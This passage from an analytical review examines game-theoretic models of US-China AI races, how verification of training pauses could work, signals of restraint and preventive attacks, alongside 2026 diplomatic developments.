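For the third, Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. The chance that an instrument will miss a violation can be estimated, but politicians decide how large a risk is acceptable. Opponents of an agreement can always demand a higher standard by describing another way a rival might cheat.

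Daley mainly argues that these problems make each other worse. Fear of spying limits what monitors may see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Critics use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. An improvement in monitoring can therefore make an agreement less likely. To slow this cycle, Daley wants monitoring systems that separate proof of compliance from other information and let the inspected state confirm what the systems collected. The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory came close to this. Researchers have tested ways of limiting disclosure in six narrow AI verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that whole systems could limit disclosure against a hostile state.

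A large training run uses enough chips and power to leave evidence before the model is finished, but monitors also need to find that evidence in time. Daley says monitors give no warning if they discover the run only after a state has trained and copied the model, so he calls for checks during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity. Gan (2026) adds in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the time available to respond can shrink during a pause. Compute limits also give less warning if developers can improve a finished model by letting it calculate for longer before it answers.

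Daley warns that nuclear arms control may offer lessons about how to verify an agreement but not about why each side would want to. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted rough parity and knew that neither could escape retaliation. A race for AI might instead give the winner a lasting monopoly. If the side in the lead expected this, it would have little reason to warn its rival, however well the monitoring protected its secrets. Daley's proposal therefore assumes that both sides expect any lead to be temporary and prefer warning to surprise, and better sensors alone cannot create those conditions.

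### Agreements as of December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have not announced limits on training or a system for verifying them. In September 2026 they agreed to a dialogue that would next meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments describing an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The quoted statements describe no way for either side to check whether the other has left out an incident.

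Before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could help both countries judge their own models, but would not by themselves let either country see the other's results.

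After Trump and Xi met, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he did not expect competition over AI to affect this commitment. Satellites and chip counts could not confirm that either country was keeping the commitment, because it concerns how commanders use a system, not how much compute went into training it.

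At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report that he said both leaders wanted regulations. The two positions are compatible if he meant national regulations.

The US and China also remain in conflict over chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries opposed the move. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls can make verification easier by keeping chips in fewer countries. But the controls also give China more reason to make its own chips, which inspectors could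 not track through TSMC. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind.

American companies have made voluntary commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and external auditors. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police", and it has no legal force.

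Outside evaluators could give the public and the American government better evidence about these companies, but the commitments don't give China the right to inspect the companies and don't apply to Chinese developers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) criticises existing AI commitments for relying on self-verification and argues that military uses require checks by several parties. Trump and Xi have not resolved their disputes over AI chips and export controls, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

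## Uncertainty about rivals' AI progress and aims

A state may be unsure how capable a rival is at building advanced AI, whether the rival is secretly building something more advanced than it admits, and what the rival would do with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. The rival's capability and aims are hidden facts, while secret building is a hidden action, which inspectors could in principle expose.

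Uncertainty about a rival's progress mattered in the race for the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project, feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. His colleagues judged ignition very unlikely, and the project continued. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies this choice between safety and speed.

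### When states don't know who is ahead

In the model, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a capability *x* between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. The winner's technology works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *η* if its rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *η* measures the enmity between the states.

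The better performer does not always win. State 1 wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)]),

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 2, 65% if it is 6, and 88% if it is 20.

Suppose both states know they are equally capable. If one cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4, and winning is worth *ηs* more to it than losing. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *s* = 2/(*mη*). With *η* at 0.9 and *m* at 6, each state chooses a safety level of 0.37, so the chance of disaster is 63%. If *m* were 2, both would choose complete safety, and if it were 20, the chance of disaster would be 89%.

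If *m* is 6 and both know that one is ahead by 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.86 and the laggard 0.29. The leader wins 80% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. Learning about a rival's capability can therefore make a race safer if the states turn out to be far apart, or more dangerous if they turn out to be close.

When each state knows only its own capability, weak states take less care because they are probably behind, while strong ones can be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, with *η* at 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

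The safest condition is one in which neither state knows even its own capability, because neither can then tell whether cutting corners would help it win or only make its victory more dangerous. Governments usually know something about their own programmes, so this is more a benchmark than a policy.

The historical evidence fits the model less closely. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information might have prevented this build-up. But the main danger of the missile race was war, not the accident with the technology that their model describes.

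### Why more information can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about information. In its earlier model of teams racing to build the first AI, the danger generally increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The teams face nearly the same choice between safety and speed as in the later model, but the team with the highest score always wins. The later model approaches this rule as *m* goes to infinity.

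Certainty about who will win makes a close rival especially dangerous. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses a safety level of *s*. To overtake, the laggard must cut its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *η*)*s*. The laggard gives up only if *s* is no more than *Δ*/*η*. If *η* is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the highest safety level at which the laggard gives up is 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *η*), up to a maximum of 1. Two strong teams can then both be careful because neither knows how close the other is.

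The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*η*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Neither capability known | Each knows its own | Both capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the third row, publicity makes the race safer even though the better performer always wins. Armstrong and colleagues note that this exception arises when enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot compared with capability. Assuming that the better performer always wins therefore makes publicity more dangerous only in some cases, but it explains why the two papers differ when enmity is high. Once luck plays a part, evenly matched states that know each other's capability gain much less from cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful. States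 that know only their own capability adjust more slowly.

The difference can also be small. With *η* at 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, the formulas for a certain winner give a chance of disaster just under 50% whether capabilities are public or private.

For AI, the effect of publishing test results would thus depend on how close the rivals are and how much a small lead matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a small lead to matter little in the early stages of a technology, when nobody knows what will work, and a lot near the end, so openness would be most useful early on. They also find that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's systems can cause a disaster too, because each state then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. When neither state knows its capability and *η* is 0.9, each chooses only 55% as much safety if both sides' precautions matter equally as it would if only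 the winner's mattered, unless it would still choose complete safety.

Neither model lets a state leave the race, attack its rival or make a deal. Information might look better in a model that allowed these choices. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the capability gap is of certain sizes, so the two sides would need some idea of the gap before they could agree.

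### Secret advances and the trust dilemma

A state that knows its rival's capability may still worry that the rival is secretly building superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act mainly to survive. They argue that both sides should still prefer not to race, because a rival might attack before the project was finished, the builders might lose control of the system, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own country's political order.

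They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. This is the same structure as the security dilemma between states that want only to be safe. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (The paper's table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but its argument requires the reverse, since otherwise restraint would be best whatever the rival did.)

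Katzke and Futerman distinguish two ways to make restraint last. Verification leaves these payoffs unchanged but gives each state reason to believe that the other is holding back. With verification, a state that starts a project can also expect the other to notice and join the race. A commitment changes the payoffs. For example, a penalty of more than 1 for racing would make restraint the better choice even if the other state raced. They doubt that any realistic penalty could do this when a state's survival is at stake, so they rely mainly on verification.

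They also warn that a leader which protected its secrets well might be in more danger, because rivals that couldn't keep up by stealing its models might attack instead.

With the payoffs above, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman therefore conclude that verification could be far from perfect. But another of their examples suggests a much higher standard. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad. It races because the second risk is larger. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90% sure that China was not going to build superintelligence.

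These answers differ because racing is worth more in the second example than in the payoff table. In the table, a state that races does almost as badly as one that its rival leaves behind, while in the second example it has a 90% chance of success. How good verification needs to be therefore depends on how dangerous leaders think winning would be, and they may disagree about this.

### Would both sides rather hold back than win?

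In a trust dilemma, each state prefers mutual restraint to winning alone. If winning alone were worth more than 10, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state wants to race regardless of what the other does.

A state that cares only about survival would prefer mutual restraint to racing, because restraint avoids the dangers of building superintelligence and winning could not make the state any safer. A state with wider ambitions may prefer to race. Suppose it faces three independent dangers on the way to victory, each with a 20% chance of ruining it. It then has about a 51% chance of avoiding all three. If it values dominance at a little more than twice what it has today, it would rather race than accept mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman's claim about secret advances therefore depends partly on an assumption about states' aims, which rivals can't observe either.

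Danger alone may not make restraint attractive either. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies competing firms and finds that when the danger persists after a firm stops, a severe but constant risk can't stop a race. If a developer faces the same 10% risk each year whether or not it takes the next step, stopping does not make it safer. A higher background risk can even prolong the race, because the firms have less future to protect. The same reasoning would apply to states if the systems they had already built remained dangerous. An agreement would then have to reduce that danger or prevent further steps from adding to it.

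Verification can still help if both states would prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. Suppose winning alone is worth 12, mutual restraint is worth 10, and a state caught cheating ends up in a race worth 1. A 19% chance of detection would be enough to make cheating worth less than restraint, but detection would have to come early enough for the other state to catch up. Trust would not be enough, because each state would cheat if it were sure that nobody was looking.

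### What the winner would do

Patell and Guest (2026) study the third unknown in *Demonstrating Restraint*, asking how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. In their model, the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The leader can send a costly signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival waits, the leader gains the advantage and chooses whether to abuse it.

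Suppose each side would lose 30 in a war. If the leader later abused its advantage, the rival would lose 100. An aggressive leader would gain 50 from this abuse, while a restrained one would gain nothing. Without a signal, the rival attacks if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the leader is aggressive.

| Signal | When the leader bears the cost | Does it reassure the rival? |
|---|---|---|
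| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it abuses its advantage | Yes, if the cost is at least 50 |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by showing restraint | Yes, if the cost is at least 50 |

A leader cannot prove that it is restrained by incurring sunk costs, because an aggressive leader has more to gain from avoiding war. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 30 to prevent war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 80 because it would also keep the chance to gain 50. In Kydd's model, restraint could prove peaceful aims because greedy states always armed at once, but here an aggressive leader can pretend to be restrained and wait.

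The signals that work usually reassure the rival without revealing what kind of leader it faces. If abusing the advantage would carry a penalty of 50 or more, even an aggressive leader has no reason to abuse it, and both kinds of leader are willing to send the signal. The rival no longer needs to know which kind it faces, so these signals solve a commitment problem rather than an information problem.

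A tied-hands signal can reveal a leader's aims in one unusual case. An aggressive leader may fear that it would lose at least 30 by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because its rival would then catch up. If the penalty for abusing the advantage is also 80 or more, the leader would rather fight at once than send the signal. The rival then learns that the leader is aggressive, but the two go to war.

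Large enough penalties may be hard to create. A government could make public promises, or require Congress to approve a first strike, to increase the penalty for breaking its word. But voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries might have little power over a state with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest suggest placing AI chips in another country, where Americans could use them remotely but the host could destroy them if the United States attacked. But a state powerful enough to dominate its rivals might seize the chips first or consider their loss trivial.

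More speculatively, the United States could build AI systems that were unable or unwilling to help threaten another country's survival. Rivals would then have to verify that the known systems worked this way and that no secret ones existed. They would also have to worry about weapons the permitted systems had helped invent. Reassuring them about US aims would therefore require the same proof that the United States had made no secret advance.

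Reassurance is easier when a rival doubts that AI will give the leader a decisive advantage. If the rival puts the chance at 50%, waiting exposes it to half as much danger as if the advantage were certain. With the same costs, it would attack only if it thought the leader was more than 60% likely to be aggressive. Patell and Guest consider such doubts realistic, and think several weak measures together might be enough to reassure a rival.

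### When a sincere leader changes

Even a sincere leader might become aggressive after it wins. Another government could take office, or the same officials could want more once they had the power to get it. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained leader changes in this way, *c* the cost of war to the rival and *V* what the rival would lose if the leader abused its advantage. A rival that is completely sure of the leader's present aims will still attack if

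*p* > *c*/*V*.

With the figures above, the threshold is 30%. If the leader had a 5% chance of becoming aggressive each year, the cumulative chance would reach about 30% after seven years. A rival that expected to catch up in four years would face only a 19% chance and would wait. The leader's restraint therefore needs to last only until the rival can protect itself again.

Patell and Guest say that such changes can also undermine a tied-hands signal. With their payoffs, however, a penalty of 50 would still deter a leader that became aggressive, because it would gain only 50 by abusing its advantage. The penalty would fail if the leader came to value dominance more, or became so powerful that nobody could enforce the penalty.

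Regular diplomacy could give the rival fresh evidence about the leader's aims, but learning that those aims are hostile is of little use once the leader is too strong to resist. A signal sent today can't establish the leader's future aims either, because even the leader may not know what it or its successors will want. A rival could therefore know everything about the present government and still have reason to attack, unless something also restrained later governments.

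## Why AI rivals might fail to commit even with good monitoring

A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from sanctions, hostile alliances or war, so nobody could enforce its earlier promises to share power. Its rival might accept superintelligence and a share of the new wealth rather than risk a war, if it could be sure of getting that share.

Powell's condition shows how extreme this shift would be. In the example of two states that share a province, no shift in power was large enough to meet the condition if war destroyed half the prize, because the destruction a later war would cause limited what the rising state could demand.

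A decisive strategic advantage could remove that protection. If the rising state will be able to take everything next year without a destructive war, the declining state can count on only this year's income, worth 1. If it fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning the half that survives a war. That chance is worth 3.5, so it fights. Monitoring would not help, because nothing in this example is hidden. Signals of restraint would help only if they still bound the leader after it had won.

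The two sides could instead agree that neither will seek such an advantage. Monitoring then becomes useful again, because each side needs to know that the other has stopped.

### How quickly a follower could catch up

Gan studies how long monitoring could sustain such an agreement. A leader and a follower agree to pause AI development for 36 months, but either could resume work in secret. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has already learned (diffusion).

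Suppose the follower is 30 units behind. Its own research adds 1 unit a month, and diffusion closes 13% of the remaining gap each month. At first it advances by 4.9 units a month, and at that pace it would cover 30 units in about six months. But there is less to copy as the gap shrinks, so it needs about twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. If *G* is the gap, *a* the follower's own monthly progress and *f* the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the catch-up time is

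ln(1 + *fG*/*a*) / *f*,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

In Gan's main example, research also speeds up as AI improves. The follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and again needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The leader could therefore pause alone for about a year before losing its lead.

If both sides pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time. Gan calls the catch-up time minus the restart time the response window.

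### When monitoring costs more than the deal is worth

In the example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both sides respect, 1 from an open race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other side does not answer in time. If monitors catch the cheating in time, the other side restarts and both end up in an open race. Cheating gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it.

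A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach 32%, and each country will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, because beyond that it would prefer the race. Let *C* be the value of the pause, *R* the value of the race and *T* the value of successful cheating. Let *w* be the response window in months and *η* the cost to each country of monitoring that would expose a cheater once a month on average. The deal is possible if

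(*η*/*w*) × ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] ≤ *C* − *R*

for both countries. The left-hand side is the cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating, and the right-hand side is what a country gains by cooperating. Gan sets *η* at 27 and assumes that restarting takes no time.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the deal after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
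| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The deal holds until month 18.9. After that, the window is shorter than 6.89 months and the deal is worth less to each country than racing, which has a value of 1. At month 24, monitors could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay for them.

If monitoring cost half as much, the deal would hold until month 31.8. Only 4.2 months of the pause would then remain, too few for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so the model would stop applying without deterrence having failed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the deal could not start. At the original monitoring cost, the deal would end at month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart.

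The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research during the pause and let inspectors check it. This would make cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, and in Gan's example it extends the deal to month 25.5. Deals between closely matched rivals are harder. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start. A deal with it would be possible at half the monitoring cost but not at the full cost.

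These dates are illustrative. Gan's single-author working paper assumes the payoffs and takes much of its calibration from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. It also sets a fixed 12-month period in which the follower could respond to a secret advance by the leader. If growing compute shortened that period too, the deal could end at month 12.4.

The assumption about what counts as losing matters even more. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake a leader that waited the full 36 months, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it against its rival before either side built such AI.

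The payoffs are also based on the assumption that a race is dangerous but tolerable. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, as Gan models it, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race, even after catching the follower cheating, so the follower need not fear getting caught. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, which makes the threat to restart more believable, so in this version the deal is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

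The model makes a deal look easier to sustain by assuming that monitors never raise false alarms and that monitoring costs only money. If inspections also revealed secrets that helped a rival, as in Coe and Vaynman's model, countries would accept less monitoring and the deal would end sooner.

### Cheating in secret and growing stronger in the open

Monitoring can deter a secret advance, which is a hidden action. The growth in compute is observable and permitted, but it makes even a fully compliant follower able to cheat faster. This happens while the visible gap between the two sides stays the same.

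If monitors could detect cheating immediately and at no cost, the deal would last longer than 18.9 months, but it would still fail if the pause went on long enough, because the time the follower needs to catch up keeps falling towards zero. Once that time is shorter than the time the leader needs to restart, even immediate detection comes too late. Early in the pause, either perfect monitoring or a binding promise not to resume development would be enough to sustain the deal, but later only the promise would work.

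Governments could restrict compute growth, which Gan treats as something nobody decides on, like economic growth in Powell's model. If the agreement also froze each side's stock of chips, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months or more. Inspectors would then have to look for hidden chips as well as hidden training, and both countries would have to give up chips they wanted for ordinary business.

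Gan also solves the model separately for each date when the countries review the deal, so the results do not show whether countries that expected the deal to fail at month 18.9 would abandon it earlier.

### A sprint near the finish

Monitoring may also affect how a race ends. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two states that can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if its system is safe, but both states suffer the same disaster if it is unsafe.

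In an invented example, the prize is worth 100, each state loses 200 in a disaster, deploying takes 10 from a state's payoff, and either state's system has a 50% chance of being safe. If a state deploys first, its expected payoff is 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. If it waits and its rival deploys, its expected payoff is −100. A state that expects its rival to deploy will therefore deploy first, even though it expects a loss.

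A state loses 100 on average from the risk of disaster whether it or its rival deploys, so the size of the disaster does not affect its choice. It would rather deploy than let its rival do so for any prize above 20, although deployment is worthwhile in itself only for a prize above 220. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region." If each state would lose 400 in a disaster, the range would run from 20 to 420. Tan concludes that a small AI disaster would not slow the race just by convincing both sides that a larger one would be terrible.

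This comparison depends on the rival deploying if the state waits. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −60, so a state would hold back if it were sure its rival would too. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that each side expects the other to keep accelerating.

Verification could change that expectation for a while. If monitors confirm early in the race that a rival is far from being able to deploy, the leader can take time to make its system safe. But if monitors later show the laggard that the leader is about to deploy, Tan expects that the laggard may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence.

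Tan argues for this sprint in words but does not derive it from the model. Tan's formula for rivals with different safety levels suggests that the laggard would sprint only under some conditions. Suppose the leader's system has a 90% chance of being safe and the laggard's has a 50% chance. The laggard would wait, because its expected loss is 20 if it waits (a 10% chance of losing 200) and 60 if it sprints. It would sprint if the leader's system had less than a 70% chance of being safe, or if the prize were worth more than 180. It would also be more tempted to sprint if it expected to lose what it already had to the winner.

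### Sharing the prize

Tan proposes combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. With the original figures, the loser would have to receive about 48% of it. Neither state would then want to deploy unless the prize was worth more than 420, the same value above which deployment would benefit the two states jointly.

The obvious weakness of prize-sharing is enforcement. Tan does not address how to make a winner pay once it dominates its rival. Suppose both states think there is only a 30% chance that the winner would pay. The promised 48% is then worth about as much as a guaranteed 14%, and the states would race for any prize above 28, compared with 20 without an agreement. Prize-sharing is meant to solve a commitment problem, but it works only if the winner can commit to paying. It would be more credible if each state held its share before either had won, provided the winner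 could not seize the loser's share afterwards.

Tan also suggests that whoever deploys a system should first deposit money with an independent custodian and lose it if the system has no safety certificate. This does not rely on the winner keeping a promise. But the deposit would have to be twice what a disaster would cost each state, 400 in this example. Tan admits that nobody could deposit that much when the risk is a global catastrophe, and that a state might think dominance is worth losing even a large deposit.

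### When restraint can sustain itself

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that rivals can sometimes restrain themselves without outside enforcement. They model two AI firms, but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A disaster would end both firms' profits. Unlike in Tan's model, a leader that stops can reduce the danger, because the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Once its rival has caught up, both firms can advance only as fast as safety research does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

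Suppose, using invented figures, that a racing firm raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both slow to the pace of safety research, these effects halve and profits grow by 5%, so each firm loses 5 percentage points of growth. A firm that slows down alone loses 10 points, because its own progress adds 10% instead of 20%.

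If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, the outcome in the model depends on the size of that risk. Below 5% a year, both firms prefer to race, and permanent pacing is impossible. Above 10%, a firm would slow down for a time even if its rival kept racing, so the race cannot be permanent. Between 5% and 10%, the firms may either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

The firms can see each other's progress in this version, so poor monitoring does not cause a race in the middle range. Both firms would be better off pacing there, and expecting any departure to restart the race can be enough to keep them pacing. Below 5%, neither better monitoring nor the ability to make binding promises would lead to restraint, because the firms do not want it. The model counts only the firms' own lost profits, so they may prefer a race that is far too dangerous for everyone else.

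Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, as happens when companies use new models internally before releasing them. This lets a firm build a lead before its rival responds. If the firms in the example discount future profits at 30% a year and the yearly risk of disaster is 6%, pacing can last only if the delay is less than about ten months. If the risk is 9%, the delay can be as long as six years, because a secret lead is worth less when disaster is more likely to end it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their internal progress.

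Neither firm can win permanently in this model. A firm that falls behind keeps some of its profits and can respond by racing, and this threat deters cheating. But a state whose rival gained a decisive strategic advantage might get no chance to respond, so the result applies to states only as long as a lead is temporary.

### Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI programme?

If rivals cannot commit to restraint, one may attack the other to stop it from getting too far ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that this would happen. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate a rival's AI programme, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have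 nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless.

Some of these doubts may be weakening. The United States and China have agreed to talks about "super intelligence", and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. But a government can take AI seriously as a source of wealth and military power without believing it would give one state control over all others.

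Nuclear weapons are a stronger reason for doubt. If war destroyed 90% of the prize in the province example, fighting would be worth only 0.7 to the declining state. It would rather wait and keep this year's income of 1, even if it were certain to lose everything afterwards.

However, leaders may be willing to risk a nuclear war that they would never choose to fight. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States took such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Suppose the declining state could strike its rival's data centres. The state would keep its present share of the income, worth 6.8, if the strike succeeded without escalation, but would be left with 0.7 if the strike led to nuclear war.

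If a state thought domination by its rival was almost as bad as nuclear war, and was certain it would be dominated unless it struck, it would strike even at a 95% risk of nuclear war. If it saw only a 10% chance of domination, it would accept a risk of at most about 9.5%, or about 5% if the strike had only an even chance of stopping the rival's programme. A state that expected to live tolerably under the winner would accept much less risk.

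The danger of an attack therefore depends heavily on how likely leaders think a rival is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and monitoring can change that estimate. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if a rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves. Monitoring that revealed one could give them a reason to strike. If the rival knew beforehand that others would see the explosion and attack, it might hold back, as Debs and Monteiro's theorem predicts. But the threat deters only if the rival believes others would risk nuclear war to carry it out.

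Experts also disagree about whether AI could give a state a decisive advantage. Some worry that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or make missile defences impenetrable. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this. Others expect spies to erode any lead. If either view is right, the shift in power would be smaller and the winner would still have reasons to keep its promises.

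A mistaken fear of losing the nuclear deterrent could still make leaders quick to act in a crisis. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so two states might both expect to win, and one might not know that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. These are information problems, and they could make war more likely even if neither side planned a preventive attack.

A crisis might also begin over Taiwan, the chipmaking island whose status China disputes. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to end in war. Better monitoring of AI training would do little to settle the dispute over the island.

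AI might eventually make commitments easier. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and let countries make binding promises. Rivals would need these tools before either came close to a decisive strategic advantage, because a rival that had gained one would have little reason to adopt them.
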